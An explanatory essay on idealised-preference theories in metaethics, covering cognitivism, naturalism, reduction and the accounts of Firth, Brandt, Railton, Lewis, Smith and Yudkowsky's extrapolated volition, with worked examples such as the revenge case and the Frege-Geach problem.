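# Idealised-preference theories in metaethics: cognitivism, naturalism and the reduction of 'good'

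## What questions are used to classify moral theories?

A friend asks you to fetch some orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, so you bring lemonade, because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what you now know. This example comes from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an online encyclopedia article on the moral theory of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence. Discussion, as well as new information, can change what a person wants. Someone set on revenge against a rival family might drop the plan after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation over time.

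According to idealised-preference theories, what someone would want under specified improved conditions, such as fuller knowledge or longer reflection, determines what is good or right. Goodness is not a separate fact that those wants help us discover. You can bring your friend the lemonade without accepting a claim this strong, because you might think that your friend's better-informed wants are only a decent guide to what is good for them, as a thermometer is a guide to the temperature.

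Philosophers disagree about how to classify idealised-preference theories. This is a disagreement in metaethics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* defines as the attempt to understand the presuppositions and commitments of moral thought, talk and practice. The usual labels, such as cognitivism and naturalism, are answers to about half a dozen questions, and answering one often leaves the others open.

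### Which things are good, and what goodness is

None of these questions is about which things are good. G. E. Moore distinguished that question from what 'good' means in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He observed that all yellow things may produce a certain vibration in the light, but that vibration is not what we mean by 'yellow'. Similarly, if someone established that only intelligence is good, that would settle which things the adjective 'good' applies to, which Moore called "the good", but not what the adjective attributes to them. Moore believed that the good could be defined but 'good' could not. His distinction is useful whether or not one accepts that 'good' is indefinable.

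Claims about which things are good, or which acts are wrong, belong to normative ethics. Schroeder (2015), in *Normative Ethics and Metaethics*, quotes a textbook comparison in which the normative ethicist is a football referee and the metaethicist is a pundit, who comments on the game without ever kicking the ball. Schroeder thinks the comparison misleads. Suppose a philosopher claims that the word 'wrong' applies to all and only those acts that fail to maximise happiness. This is a claim about a word, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that an act is wrong just in case it fails to maximise happiness, and that is a moral claim of the most general kind. (Theories on which moral words merely express approval or condemnation mostly escape this, since a description of what people use a word to do does not itself condemn anything.)

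Idealised-preference theories are in the same position as the claim about happiness. If 'right' applies to whatever people would want after full reflection, it applies however surprising those wants turn out to be. The formula does not list which acts are right or wrong, so whether eating cows is wrong remains an open question until somebody works out what the people in question would want.

### Belief, truth and kinds of fact

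Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers around the world most of the standard questions used to classify moral theories in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, and 1,785 took part. Their answers roughly show how unsettled each question is.

One question is whether moral sentences state beliefs. 'Torture is wrong' looks like the same sort of sentence as 'torture is widespread', and cognitivists think it is. They hold that moral judgments are beliefs and that moral sentences can be true or false. Non-cognitivists think the grammar is misleading, and that a person who calls torture wrong is mainly doing something other than describing it, such as condemning it or expressing disapproval. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 69% of respondents accepted or leaned towards cognitivism and 21% towards non-cognitivism.

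Cognitivists hold that moral claims can be true or false, but they disagree about whether any are true. Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, agree that moral talk commits us to moral properties and facts, but they think none exist. They see morality much as most people see astrology. A horoscope makes an intelligible claim about the influence of the planets, but there is no such influence. About 5% of the philosophers who answered this part of the survey leaned towards error theory.

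If some moral claims are true, what kind of fact makes them true? Naturalists answer that moral facts are natural facts, usually identified as those that scientific methods can tell us about. Supernaturalists typically appeal to facts about God. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are a kind of their own, neither natural nor supernatural. When the survey offered five positions together and let respondents endorse more than one, 32% chose naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism (roughly, the view that moral truths result from a process of deliberation or agreement) and 11% expressivism, a form of non-cognitivism.

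The scientific test is imprecise. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau holds that more basic natural facts entirely constitute moral facts, which sounds like naturalism, but he rejects the label because he thinks we know moral facts by intuition and reflection, not by scientific methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) reports that some critics count him as a naturalist anyway, and concludes that the whole matter is "a bit of a muddle". So whether a theory counts as naturalist may depend on whether one asks what moral facts consist in or how people discover them.

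Whether moral facts depend on attitudes is a separate question from whether they are natural, because they could in principle be natural either way. A fact is stance-independent if it does not depend on any agent's beliefs or attitudes. For example, a glacier is shrinking regardless of what anyone thinks about it. A film's popularity is stance-dependent because it consists in people liking the film, but it is still a natural fact, which a pollster can measure.

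Some definitions of naturalism include stance-independence, for example the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on naturalism. In what follows, 'naturalism' means only that moral facts or properties are natural, and whether they are stance-independent is a separate question.

Authors disagree more about what 'realism' means. In *Moral realism*, Sayre-McCord (2005) holds that realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true, while only some accounts add independence from human thought. Other authors treat independence as the defining feature of realism. In the survey, 62% favoured moral realism and 26% anti-realism, but the question gave only these two names, so respondents may have understood them differently.

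The choice matters a good deal for theories about preferences. For this reason, Allan (2015), in the self-published *A Taxonomy of Meta-ethical Theories*, gives cognitivism and realism separate scales. If 'promise-keeping is right' just reports the speaker's own approval, the sentence is true or false, but an attitude makes it true. Allan therefore classifies this view as cognitivist and anti-realist. Ideal observer theory, on which the preferences of an impartial and perfectly informed observer set the moral standard, gets the same classification. Both views could count as realist by Sayre-McCord's looser definition.

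Another question is how moral judgment relates to motivation. Judgment internalists hold that judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, at least in a rational person. If someone seems to agree sincerely that they ought to give money to famine relief but feels no inclination to do so, internalists must conclude that this person has not really made the judgment or is to that extent irrational. Externalists hold that the link between judgment and motivation is common, and perhaps very reliable, but can fail in a rational person who judges sincerely. Philosophers divided almost evenly, with 41% for internalism and 39% for externalism, and a quarter gave some other answer.

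### Words, concepts and properties

The last classifying question is whether 'good' can be reduced, that is, roughly, whether we can say what goodness is without using moral terms. The question is ambiguous because it could be about the word 'good', the concept or the property.

The English 'wrong', the German 'unrecht' and the Swahili 'vibaya' are different words that may well express the same concept, according to Laskowski and Finlay in *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics*. They take concepts to be the psychological resources that enable us to have thoughts. A property is a characteristic of things in the world, such as the redness that a fire truck shares with a tomato. We use concepts to think about properties and objects, and two concepts can pick out the same one. The concepts 'morning star' and 'evening star' both pick out the planet Venus, and a person could have both for a lifetime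 without realising that they do. Water is the more useful case for metaethics. People had the concept of water long before anyone had the concept of H2O, so these are different concepts, even though they pick out the same substance.

So a difference in meaning does not establish a difference in property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics*, badness and painfulness might be a single property even if neither concept can be analysed in terms of the other.

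It is harder to say when two properties *are* the same. Every triangle has three angles and three sides, and nothing could have one feature without the other. Some philosophers conclude that being triangular and being trilateral are one property. Others say they are two, because one concerns angles and the other concerns sides. Metaphysicians have not settled this, and at least one prominent argument for moral naturalism depends on the first view.

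Whole sentences can also be classified as analytic or synthetic. 'Ophthalmologists are doctors' is analytic, because its truth depends only on what its words mean. 'Ophthalmologists are rich' is synthetic, because its truth also depends on how much money ophthalmologists have. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, proposed that a sentence is analytic if replacing words with their synonyms turns it into a truth of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) explains this test with the same example. Replacing 'ophthalmologists' with 'doctors that specialize on eyes' gives 'all doctors that specialize on eyes are doctors', which is true by logic alone, whatever one puts in place of 'doctors' and 'eyes'.

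The terms 'a priori' and 'a posteriori' concern how we know something. We know something a posteriori when we learn it by observation, as when we look outside to find out whether it is raining. We know a priori that twice two is four, because we can work it out by thinking, without relying on observed cases.

Immanuel Kant argued that not all a priori truths are analytic. We know that 7 + 5 = 12 without experiment, but he held that the concept of 12 is not contained in the concepts of 7, 5 and addition, so this a priori truth is synthetic. Frege set out to show that arithmetic is analytic. W. V. Quine later doubted that there is a real distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. Of the philosophers in the 2020 survey, 62% accepted the distinction and 26% rejected it.

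A priori truths need not be obvious. For example, no observation of the world bears on whether 8,633 is prime, but a person can understand the question perfectly and not know the answer until they do the arithmetic. It is not prime, since it equals 89 × 97.

Something similar may hold for meanings. If a correct analysis of a concept had to be obvious to everyone who has the concept, no analysis could be both correct and informative. Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis. Some analyses seem to be both, so Laskowski and Finlay infer that some analytic truths are not obvious. A proposed definition of 'good' could therefore be correct and analytic even if it is surprising or takes hard thought to recognise as correct.

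### Reduction and the five labels

A reduction of goodness explains what goodness is in terms that are not moral or normative. The standard example is hedonism, the claim that goodness is pleasure. An analytic hedonist holds that 'good' means 'pleasant', and that careful reflection on the concept would reveal this. A synthetic hedonist holds that the two words differ in meaning but name the same property, just as 'water' and 'H2O' name the same substance. Both think goodness is pleasure, but they disagree about how anyone could come to know this.

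Some naturalists reject reduction. They think that goodness is a natural property but that 'goodness' is the only term we have for it, so they offer no reduction in either form. A reductionist could also reject naturalism, for example by reducing goodness to what God approves of. The word 'reduction' is itself ambiguous. Some philosophers count any identity as a reduction, while others require the reducing property to be more fundamental than the reduced one. The two requirements conflict, because if goodness and pleasure are the same property, neither can be more fundamental than the other.

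Extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's version of an idealised-preference theory. On it, 'right' picks out the result of extending a person's present way of deciding with more knowledge, more arguments and better self-understanding. Arbital classifies the theory under five labels, with a short explanation of each:

- **Cognitivist:** moral propositions can be true or false, and a person can believe that something is right and be mistaken.
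- **Naturalist:** moral propositions are not irreducible, and they do not rest on non-natural properties.
- **Externalist:** a sufficiently powerful agent need not act on moral propositions. A machine built to make paperclips goes on making paperclips, without disagreeing with anyone about what is right.
- **Reductionist:** rightness is the sort of thing that someone could potentially compute.
- **More synthetic than analytic:** pondering the word 'right' will not reveal exactly what a person's extrapolated volition is, because nobody has a priori knowledge of their own starting state of mind or enough computing power to complete the process.

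The same article also describes the theory as morally realist, in the sense that there is a fact of the matter about how right something is. The article's explanations of these labels do not always match the standard definitions, so the later sections check whether each label fits the theory under both.

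## Which theories define the good by idealised preferences?

Most idealised-preference theories fit one template. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) says roughly that something of the right sort is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He adds that a complete theory has to answer five questions, namely what attitude valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the "if and only if" holds in every possible situation or only happens to hold.

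The template would also be true if goodness were a separate fact that perfectly informed people always detected. Idealised-preference theorists usually make the stronger claim that a thing's goodness consists in the fact that someone would value it under the right conditions.

### An impartial observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth answered the 'who' question with an imaginary being. The analysis covers moral words in general. For 'right', it looks roughly like this:

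*x is right if and only if any ideal observer would, under certain conditions, react to x with a certain kind of approval.*

An ideal observer has six traits:

- omniscience about the non-moral facts
- 'omnipercipience', the ability to imagine all of those facts vividly, including what each possible act would lead to
- disinterestedness, so that no particular person or thing gets special weight
- dispassionateness, so that emotions such as jealousy or personal hatred play no part
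- consistency
- normality in every other respect.

Firth limited the observer's omniscience to non-moral facts for a good reason. If we had to stipulate that the observer already knows which acts are right, the definition would use the very notion that it is supposed to explain. (Whether the remaining traits are free of moral content is a further dispute.)

Nobody has to believe that such observers exist. Courts similarly ask what a reasonable person would have done, without assuming that this person is real.

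*Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) classes Firth's theory as dispositional, because it concerns how an observer *would* react, and absolute, because the standard stays the same whoever is speaking. On Firth's theory, if one person calls a tax just and another calls it unjust, they contradict each other because they are making opposite claims about the same observers. If each were only reporting a personal reaction, both could be speaking truly.

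### One person's better-informed desires

Firth's observer has no special concern for the person whose life is in question. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) instead begins with that person's own desires and asks which of them would hold up under treatment. Brandt called the treatment 'cognitive psychotherapy'. The person brings the relevant available information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, while nobody praises, threatens or moralises. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it. In Brandt's proposed usage, then,

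*x is good for A if and only if A would desire x after cognitive psychotherapy.*

Someone who was bitten by a dog at the age of four might turn down every invitation to a house with a dog, even though they know that most dogs are harmless. On Brandt's account, their fear is irrational if it would fade when they vividly called this fact to mind each time the fear arose. If it would survive any amount of such reflection, it is rational in Brandt's sense, however odd it looks to other people. Whether the fear is rational therefore depends on what effect reflection would have on that particular person.

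Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, acknowledges a debt to Brandt's work but fears that Brandt would find much of the result wrong-headed. Railton starts from the idea that a person's actual wants are a poor foundation for their good, because they often reflect ignorance or confusion. If knowing something better would make you wish you had never sought it, your wanting it now does little to recommend it.

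Railton's remedy is to imagine A+, an improved version of a person A. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about A's body, mind, circumstances and history, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he were in A's actual position.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He craves a glass of milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluid would soon help and would probably ease his homesickness too. Lonnie-Plus, the idealised version of Lonnie, knows all this. He also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find clear liquids, and what would happen if the dehydration continued. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to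 want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place.

Railton says that Lonnie has an *objective interest* in drinking clear liquids, and gives this definition:

*x is good for A, in the non-moral sense, if and only if x would satisfy one of A's objective interests.*

'Non-moral' signals that this is about what benefits A, which may have nothing to do with what is morally right.

According to Railton, Lonnie has an objective interest in drinking clear liquids because of facts such as the state of his body and the effects of different drinks, not because Lonnie-Plus would have certain wants. Lonnie-Plus would rely on these facts, and they also explain why he would want what he does. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. If someone who knew all the relevant physics gave a certain rate of decay in a piece of uranium a probability of one fifth, the physics would explain the estimate, not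 the other way round.

This makes Railton a borderline member of the group. The adviser's hypothetical wants pick out which facts count towards Lonnie's good, but it is those facts that make things good for him. Other theorists in this section give the wants a larger role, and this difference bears on whether these theories make goodness depend on attitudes.

Railton also wants objective interests to explain why some people fare better than others. Tad, another traveller in the same condition as Lonnie, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and feels better, while Lonnie drinks his milk and gets worse. Both men act on their wants, but only Tad's wants match his interests. Believing that his wants matched his interests would not have helped Lonnie.

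Later, Lonnie sees a familiar 7-Up sign in a shop window. He drinks several bottles that day and wakes up feeling much better. After a few more such trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he feels ill abroad, perhaps without ever learning why they help. In this way, a person's objective interests can shape their wants through trial and error. Railton adds that the process is unreliable and that many people never discover some of their most basic interests.

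### Why ask for advice?

Railton treats A+ as an adviser, whose wants for A take A's ignorance into account. He does not define A's good as what A+ wants for himself, because the improvements that turn A into A+ also change what he needs. A+ presumably wants no more information, because he has all there is. If A should want whatever A+ wants for himself, then learning more would be no part of A's good, which is absurd for someone like Lonnie, who badly needs to find out what is wrong with him.

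Michael Smith (2024) makes the same choice in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. He calls the alternative the 'exemplar' model, on which a person should do whatever their ideal counterpart does. He imagines someone whose only desire is for as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and who would get more pleasure in the long run from eating an apple than from eating a chocolate. The ideal counterpart chooses the apple easily, but the actual person, with the chocolate in front of them, can resist it only by a painful effort of self-control. If that pain would outweigh the extra pleasure from the apple, a good adviser would tell them to eat the chocolate. On the exemplar model they should still eat the apple, because their counterpart, who doesn't have to make that effort, would eat it.

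Railton concedes that, even on the adviser model, A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own present desires when he imagines being A. He treats this as a measurement problem of a kind that also arises in finding out people's ordinary preferences, since reflecting on a preference can change it. He thinks the problem calls for caution about particular claims about someone's interests, but does not show that there are no such interests.

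### From a person's good to what is right

So far Railton has defined only what is good for one person, and he notes that even a complete moral sceptic could accept this much. To reach morality he needs an account of rightness. Moral assessment, he observes, is mainly about cases in which several people's interests are at stake, and the interests of the strongest party do not automatically win. He concludes that moral norms express what is rational from a 'social point of view', which is impartial and equally concerned with everyone affected. This gives, roughly:

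*x is right if and only if people with full and vivid information would rationally approve of x, counting equally the interests of everyone whom x might affect.*

Since the people approving are fully informed, they count objective interests. They would give weight to Lonnie's need for clear fluids, not to his craving for milk. Rightness also comes in degrees, depending on how closely an act or practice approaches the standard.

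The step is large because counting interests equally requires comparing them between people, and Railton acknowledges that he needs a strong assumption here. He supposes that fully informed people could ask themselves whether it would matter more to be one person with one interest satisfied or another person with a different interest satisfied. He also supposes that their answers would be fairly definite and would mostly agree.

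Railton's definition also implies a particular moral theory. A follower of Kant and a utilitarian could both accept that rightness is rationality from a social point of view. But Railton also takes rationality to be the efficient pursuit of people's non-moral good, which makes his theory a form of consequentialism (the view that the rightness of acts depends on their outcomes). Firth's definition, by contrast, specifies the observer in detail but leaves open what the observer would favour.

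### Desiring to desire, and agreeing in desire

Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) examined the general template in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Lewis's version concerns what is valuable in general, rather than what benefits one person or which acts are right.

His answer to the question about attitudes is that valuing something is not the same as desiring it. An addict may desire a drug intensely and hate having the desire. This person does not value the drug. What they value is a clear head, which at the moment they do not even desire, though they wish that they did. So to value something, in his view, is to desire to desire it. His ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question, because someone with little idea what a certain way of life would be like is a poor judge of its value. 'We' are the speaker and people with similar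 dispositions. Filling in the template gives:

*x is a value if and only if we would be disposed, given the fullest imaginative acquaintance with x, to desire to desire x.*

Railton's definition also has two levels of wanting, but they belong to different versions of one person. The idealised version, A+, wants the actual person, A, to want something. In Lewis's definition, a single mind has both the desire and the desire about that desire.

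Smith's version is the most demanding. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates the theory of his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, on which moral judgments are beliefs about the desires that we would all converge on if we were fully rational. Smith spells out in his 2024 paper what full rationality involves. A fully rational person is neither ignorant nor mistaken about how to achieve their ends, and the strength of their desire for a means reflects how much they want the end and how likely the means is to achieve it. They desire whatever they would desire if they vividly imagined it. Their desires are also suitably general, and form a coherent and unified set. In this condition, as Smith puts it, their desires are immune to reasoned criticism. Then:

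*x is desirable if and only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism would desire x.*

(Strictly, this concerns things that people desire for their own sake.)

Smith brings in everyone because he thinks that when we call something morally valuable, we claim that any rational creature would have reason to care about it. His contribution to the symposium supports this by contrasting devotion to justice with the love that led the people of Leningrad to endure a siege for their city. If asked why they loved Leningrad and not Berlin, they could have answered that they grew up there, and they would have felt no need to show that Berliners were making a mistake. Smith thinks that people who fight for justice, however, believe that it deserves their devotion and that someone who cares nothing for it is going wrong. *The Moral Problem* extended the requirement to every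 possible rational being. Smith later gave as his reason that mere agreement among the people who happen to exist would still be arbitrary.

Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, summarises Smith's view of rightness: the right act is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Smith also restricted the content of these desires, so that only some count as moral, such as the desire that people flourish or that everyone receive equal concern and respect. In the symposium he says that his theory of rightness does not compete with Lewis's theory of value, because a theory of rightness is best derived partly from a theory of value.

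A definition like this could be correct even if nothing satisfied it. If fully rational agents would not agree, nothing is desirable in Smith's sense. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith justified neither the demand for agreement nor his confidence that we would reach it. Smith now thinks his original argument for agreement failed.

### Extrapolated volition and its ancestor

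Yudkowsky's theory starts with one person's whole way of deciding, including the moral part of it. According to Arbital, the extrapolation goes in three main directions:

- increased knowledge, meaning more true beliefs about facts and about the likely results of acts
- increased consideration of arguments, meaning the ability to consider more of them and to judge which are valid
- increased reflectivity, meaning greater knowledge of oneself and, to some degree, greater self-control.

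The article illustrates reflectivity with someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes this wish comes from the goodness of their heart. If they could see a printout of all their emotions at work, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. The article acknowledges that self-control raises a further problem, since somebody has to say which parts of a person should control the others.

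In the form used for the other theories, the definition is roughly:

*x is right, as A uses the word at time t, if and only if x meets the standard that results from extending A's way of deciding at t in these three directions.*

The standard starts with what A already values, such as life, health and happiness, and adds the arguments that might change A's mind about them. Things other than good arguments could also change A's mind, such as the article's example of a pattern of rotating spirals that in effect hacks the brain. So the standard also includes the conditions A would endorse for telling valid arguments from mere influences. Railton's adviser starts with full information and skill at choosing means to ends, whereas Yudkowsky's process explicitly includes moral argument.

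According to Arbital, the theory's closest academic antecedents include the ideal adviser theories of Railton and the economist John Harsanyi, Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, and the reflective equilibrium of Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. Moral functionalism holds that moral terms name whatever properties fill the roles laid down by mature folk morality. Goodman described reflective equilibrium for logic, where we give up a rule of inference if it licenses conclusions we cannot accept, and give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Rawls applied the same method to justice, adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together.

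Reflective equilibrium resembles extrapolation, since in both a person starts with their current views and revises them in response to argument. But reflective equilibrium is a method for justifying moral beliefs, and it leaves open what would make them true. A jury that has weighed all the evidence carefully may be justified in finding a defendant guilty and still be wrong, because guilt consists in having committed the crime. Likewise, someone who thinks that moral facts are independent of all attitudes can use reflective equilibrium to look for them and end up with a fully coherent set of false beliefs. On Yudkowsky's theory, a complete and correct extrapolation cannot be wrong in this way, because its result is what 'right' refers to.

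A philosopher can hold a definition of this kind and also use reflective equilibrium as a method. Smith defined desirability in terms of ideal reasoners, and in the 1990s he took reflective equilibrium to be how ordinary people try to work out what ideal reasoners would want. He also notes the method's well-known "garbage in, garbage out" weakness, which is that making a person's starting beliefs coherent does not help if those beliefs have no credibility.

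### The definitions side by side

| Theory | Whose attitude | Which attitude | What improves | What it defines | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | Any ideal observer | Approval or a similar reaction | Non-moral knowledge, imagination, impartiality, calm, consistency | Moral terms in general | Analysis of meaning |
| Brandt's rational desire | The person concerned | Desire | Vivid, repeated attention to available information | Personal good | Reform |
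| Railton's adviser | An improved version of the person | Wanting the actual person to want or seek something | Information, imagination, skill at choosing means | Personal good, and then rightness | Reform |
| Lewis's dispositional theory | The speaker and similar people | Desiring to desire | Imaginative acquaintance with the thing | Value | Analysis of meaning |
| Smith's converging agents | All fully rational agents | Desire | Knowledge, imagination, coherence and unity of desires | Desirability, and then rightness | Analysis of concepts |
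| Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition | The person using the word 'right' | Whatever guides their decisions | Knowledge, arguments, self-understanding | Rightness | Disputed; see below |

The differences shown in the last column affect which objections a theory has to answer. An analysis of meaning is supposed to capture what speakers already mean, so evidence that competent speakers mean something else by 'right' would count directly against Firth's analysis.

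This matters less to Brandt and Railton, because they propose improved uses for old words. Brandt thought ordinary evaluative language was too vague to be worth capturing exactly. Railton calls his own proposals "reforming naturalistic definitions" and says that nobody can prove or disprove a definition. He would judge his by whether they express recognisable notions of goodness and rightness and whether they help to build good empirical theories about people and societies. He accepts that if the theories turned out to be bad, the definitions would be unpersuasive too.

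A third option would be a discovered identity, like that between water and H2O, but none of the six theories is a clear example. Yudkowsky's is the hardest to place, because Arbital calls the link between 'right' and the extrapolated standard analytic, but then describes the theory as more synthetic than analytic.

### A case of revenge

Suppose a rival merchant has cheated Marco's brother out of his business. Marco plans to burn down the merchant's warehouse and expects to feel at peace afterwards. But the merchant's sons would retaliate, the feud would last for years, and Marco's feeling of peace would be gone in a week. Marco also does not realise that much of his anger is really guilt about refusing his brother's request for help.

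Railton's theory starts with Marco's own good. Marco-Plus knows about the sons and how briefly the satisfaction would last, so he would not want Marco to take revenge. Extrapolated volition probably gives a similar answer. Marco would learn the same facts, but he would also hear arguments about what revenge does to a society over time and come to see the guilt behind his anger. Firth's observer would know everything that Marco-Plus knows and feel none of Marco's hatred, and would very likely disapprove.

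In a different version of the case, nobody would ever find out who started the fire, so there would be no retaliation, and Marco would take deep satisfaction in it for the rest of his life. He would also still want revenge if he knew every fact, had heard every argument and understood himself completely.

Railton would have to say that the revenge may well be good for Marco. He accepts that some people might have objective interests in things the rest of us find repulsive, and he thinks ruling this out would be wishful thinking. He can still call the arson wrong, because the merchant, the sons and everyone who works in the warehouse have interests that count as much as Marco's.

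On Firth's theory, the observer takes Marco's satisfaction into account as one fact among others, and the fact that Marco would endorse the revenge has no special authority. The observer still might not disapprove, because kindness is not among the six traits and a calm, impartial person might feel that a swindler deserves to suffer. The verdict depends on how an otherwise normal human being would react after losing all personal attachments, and it applies equally to Marco and the merchant.

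On the individual version of Yudkowsky's theory, each person's extrapolated way of deciding determines what that person means by "right". Marco's approves of burning down the warehouse, so he speaks truly if he calls it right. A neighbour who calls it wrong may also be speaking truly, since the neighbour's own extrapolation may disapprove of it.

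## Do these theories make moral claims true or false, and by what facts?

Suppose Marco says it is right to burn down the warehouse, but would drop the plan if he heard a few good arguments against revenge. According to the individual version of extrapolated volition, his claim is false, however sure he feels, because he is mistaken about where his own way of deciding would lead. In a similar way, you can be sure you will enjoy a party and then not enjoy it.

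A claim about what someone would want is an ordinary claim about how a mind would respond to certain conditions. There can be evidence for and against it, and people can be wrong about it. So if 'right' applies to whatever someone would want under improved conditions, then anyone who judges an act right holds a belief, and those wants determine whether it is true. This is cognitivism, which is probably the easiest of the labels to justify for idealised-preference theories.

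Arbital compares moral judgment with counting. If you miscount six apples on a table, your belief about their number is false, and there would still be six if nobody were looking. In the same way, an uneven division of a pie can be unfair even if none of the people eating it notice. When you count, your brain carries out a procedure that sometimes goes wrong, and you are trying to find the answer it would give if it went right. Yudkowsky thinks judgments of rightness work the same way, but with a far more complicated procedure.

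### Reporting an attitude and expressing one

Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains their view by contrasting two ways to show that you dislike something. You can say "I dislike it", which is true or false, or you can boo, which can be insincere but not false. Emotivists, who were among the earliest non-cognitivists, thought that 'torture is wrong' works much more like the boo.

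Idealised-preference theories treat moral claims as reports of attitudes rather than expressions of them. The attitude usually belongs to someone better informed than the speaker, often a hypothetical person, but the claim 'any ideal observer would disapprove of torture' still describes that attitude.

The comparison with booing runs into trouble when a moral sentence is part of a longer one. Peter Geach published the standard example in 1965:

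1. If tormenting the cat is bad, then it is bad to get your little brother to torment it.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So it is bad to get your little brother to torment the cat.

This is plainly a valid argument. But an argument is valid only if its words keep the same meaning throughout. (A feather is light, and what is light cannot be dark, but it doesn't follow that a feather cannot be dark.) Suppose 'tormenting the cat is bad' in line 2 only expresses disapproval of tormenting the cat. The same words can't mean this in line 1, because you could accept line 1 without objecting to tormenting cats. This is the embedding problem, also known as the Frege-Geach problem.

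The problem doesn't arise on Firth's analysis. Line 1 becomes 'if any ideal observer would disapprove of tormenting the cat, then any ideal observer would disapprove of getting your little brother to torment it'. The claim supposed in line 1 is the same one asserted in line 2, so the conclusion follows as it would in an ordinary factual argument.

Expressivists, the modern successors of the emotivists, explain what a moral sentence means by the state of mind it expresses, so they have to say what state of mind line 1 expresses. Simon Blackburn proposed in 1984 that such conditionals express an attitude towards other attitudes, so someone who accepts line 1 approves of letting disapproval of tormenting the cat lead to disapproval of getting a little brother to do it. If they also disapprove of tormenting the cat but don't mind getting their brother to do it, their attitudes clash. Critics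 reply that this clash is not a contradiction and looks more like the failing of someone who approves of daily exercise but doesn't exercise.

Allan Gibbard's later theory treats moral judgments as something like plans, and represents each judgment by the combinations of facts and plans it rules out. In the cat example there are four possible plans, because a plan can allow or forbid tormenting the cat and allow or forbid getting your brother to do it. Line 1 rules out the plan that forbids tormenting the cat but allows getting your brother to do it. Line 2 rules out both plans that allow tormenting the cat. The only plan left forbids both acts, as line 3 requires. This is the right result, but philosophers still dispute whether expressivists can explain why plans conflict in the way beliefs do.

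Cian Dorr raises a related objection about reasoning from moral premises to factual conclusions. Suppose you accept that if an act is wrong, George will do it. You then decide that hitting Sam is wrong, and infer that George will hit Sam. If expressivists are right, your decision only changed your own attitudes, so drawing a conclusion about George from it looks like wishful thinking. On Firth's theory, you have formed a new belief about how ideal observers would react, which together with the conditional supports the conclusion about George in the normal way. Some philosophers think that any good solution to the embedding problem would also answer Dorr's objection.

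Michael Smith raised another difficulty, about uncertainty. You can be unsure whether something is wrong while thinking that it matters enormously if it is, and your view may or may not be likely to change when you learn more. Moral judgments therefore vary separately in certainty, importance and stability. Desires seem to vary only in strength and stability, which leaves nothing to represent how certain you are. Beliefs about what someone would want, like other beliefs, come in degrees of confidence.

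These arguments help every cognitivist equally. A hedonist or a follower of Moore can also use them, so they don't show that the relevant beliefs are about anybody's preferences.

### Expressivists can talk about better-informed attitudes too

A theory that appeals to fuller knowledge and longer reflection is not necessarily cognitivist. An expressivist can consistently say, "I see nothing wrong with eating meat, but I might be mistaken, because I might think differently if I knew more about animals."

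Blackburn's quasi-realism aims to show that we are entitled to talk as if moral judgments were true or false even though, in his view, they do not describe moral facts. People have attitudes towards attitudes. They admire opinions that come from knowledge and sympathy, and they distrust opinions formed in ignorance or anger. An expressivist can therefore treat 'I might be mistaken' as expressing a willingness to adopt whatever attitudes would result from changes the speaker regards as improvements, and need not define 'wrong' in terms of those attitudes.

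In Gibbard's terms, a person could plan to do whatever they would want after long reflection, which is a plan about whose advice to take. Someone else might plan to trust their gut reactions instead. They would disagree about what to do, but neither would have misunderstood the word 'right'.

Expressivists who accept minimalism about truth can even say that moral sentences are true. On the minimalist view, calling a sentence true only affirms it, so an expressivist who is willing to say "torture is wrong" can also say "it is true that torture is wrong". For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes non-cognitivists as denying that moral sentences are true or false in a *substantial* sense.

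The sentence 'the right act is the one we would want if we were better informed' can belong to a cognitivist or an expressivist theory. Firth treats a sentence like it as an account of what rightness is. An expressivist treats it as a moral claim that expresses the speaker's support for informed attitudes. The two views disagree about someone who accepts that every ideal observer would condemn an act of arson but still calls it right. Firth has to say that this person contradicts themselves, perhaps without noticing, while Blackburn can consider their attitude appalling but consistent.

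The properties involved may not separate them either. Suikkanen (2016), in *Naturalism in Metaethics*, reports that Gibbard takes moral words to pick out natural properties, possibly very long lists of alternatives such as giving to charity or helping an old person across the street. An expressivist of this sort could accept that all right acts share the property of being what informed people would want. This expressivist would add that calling an act right also expresses an attitude towards acts with that property, which no purely descriptive words would do.

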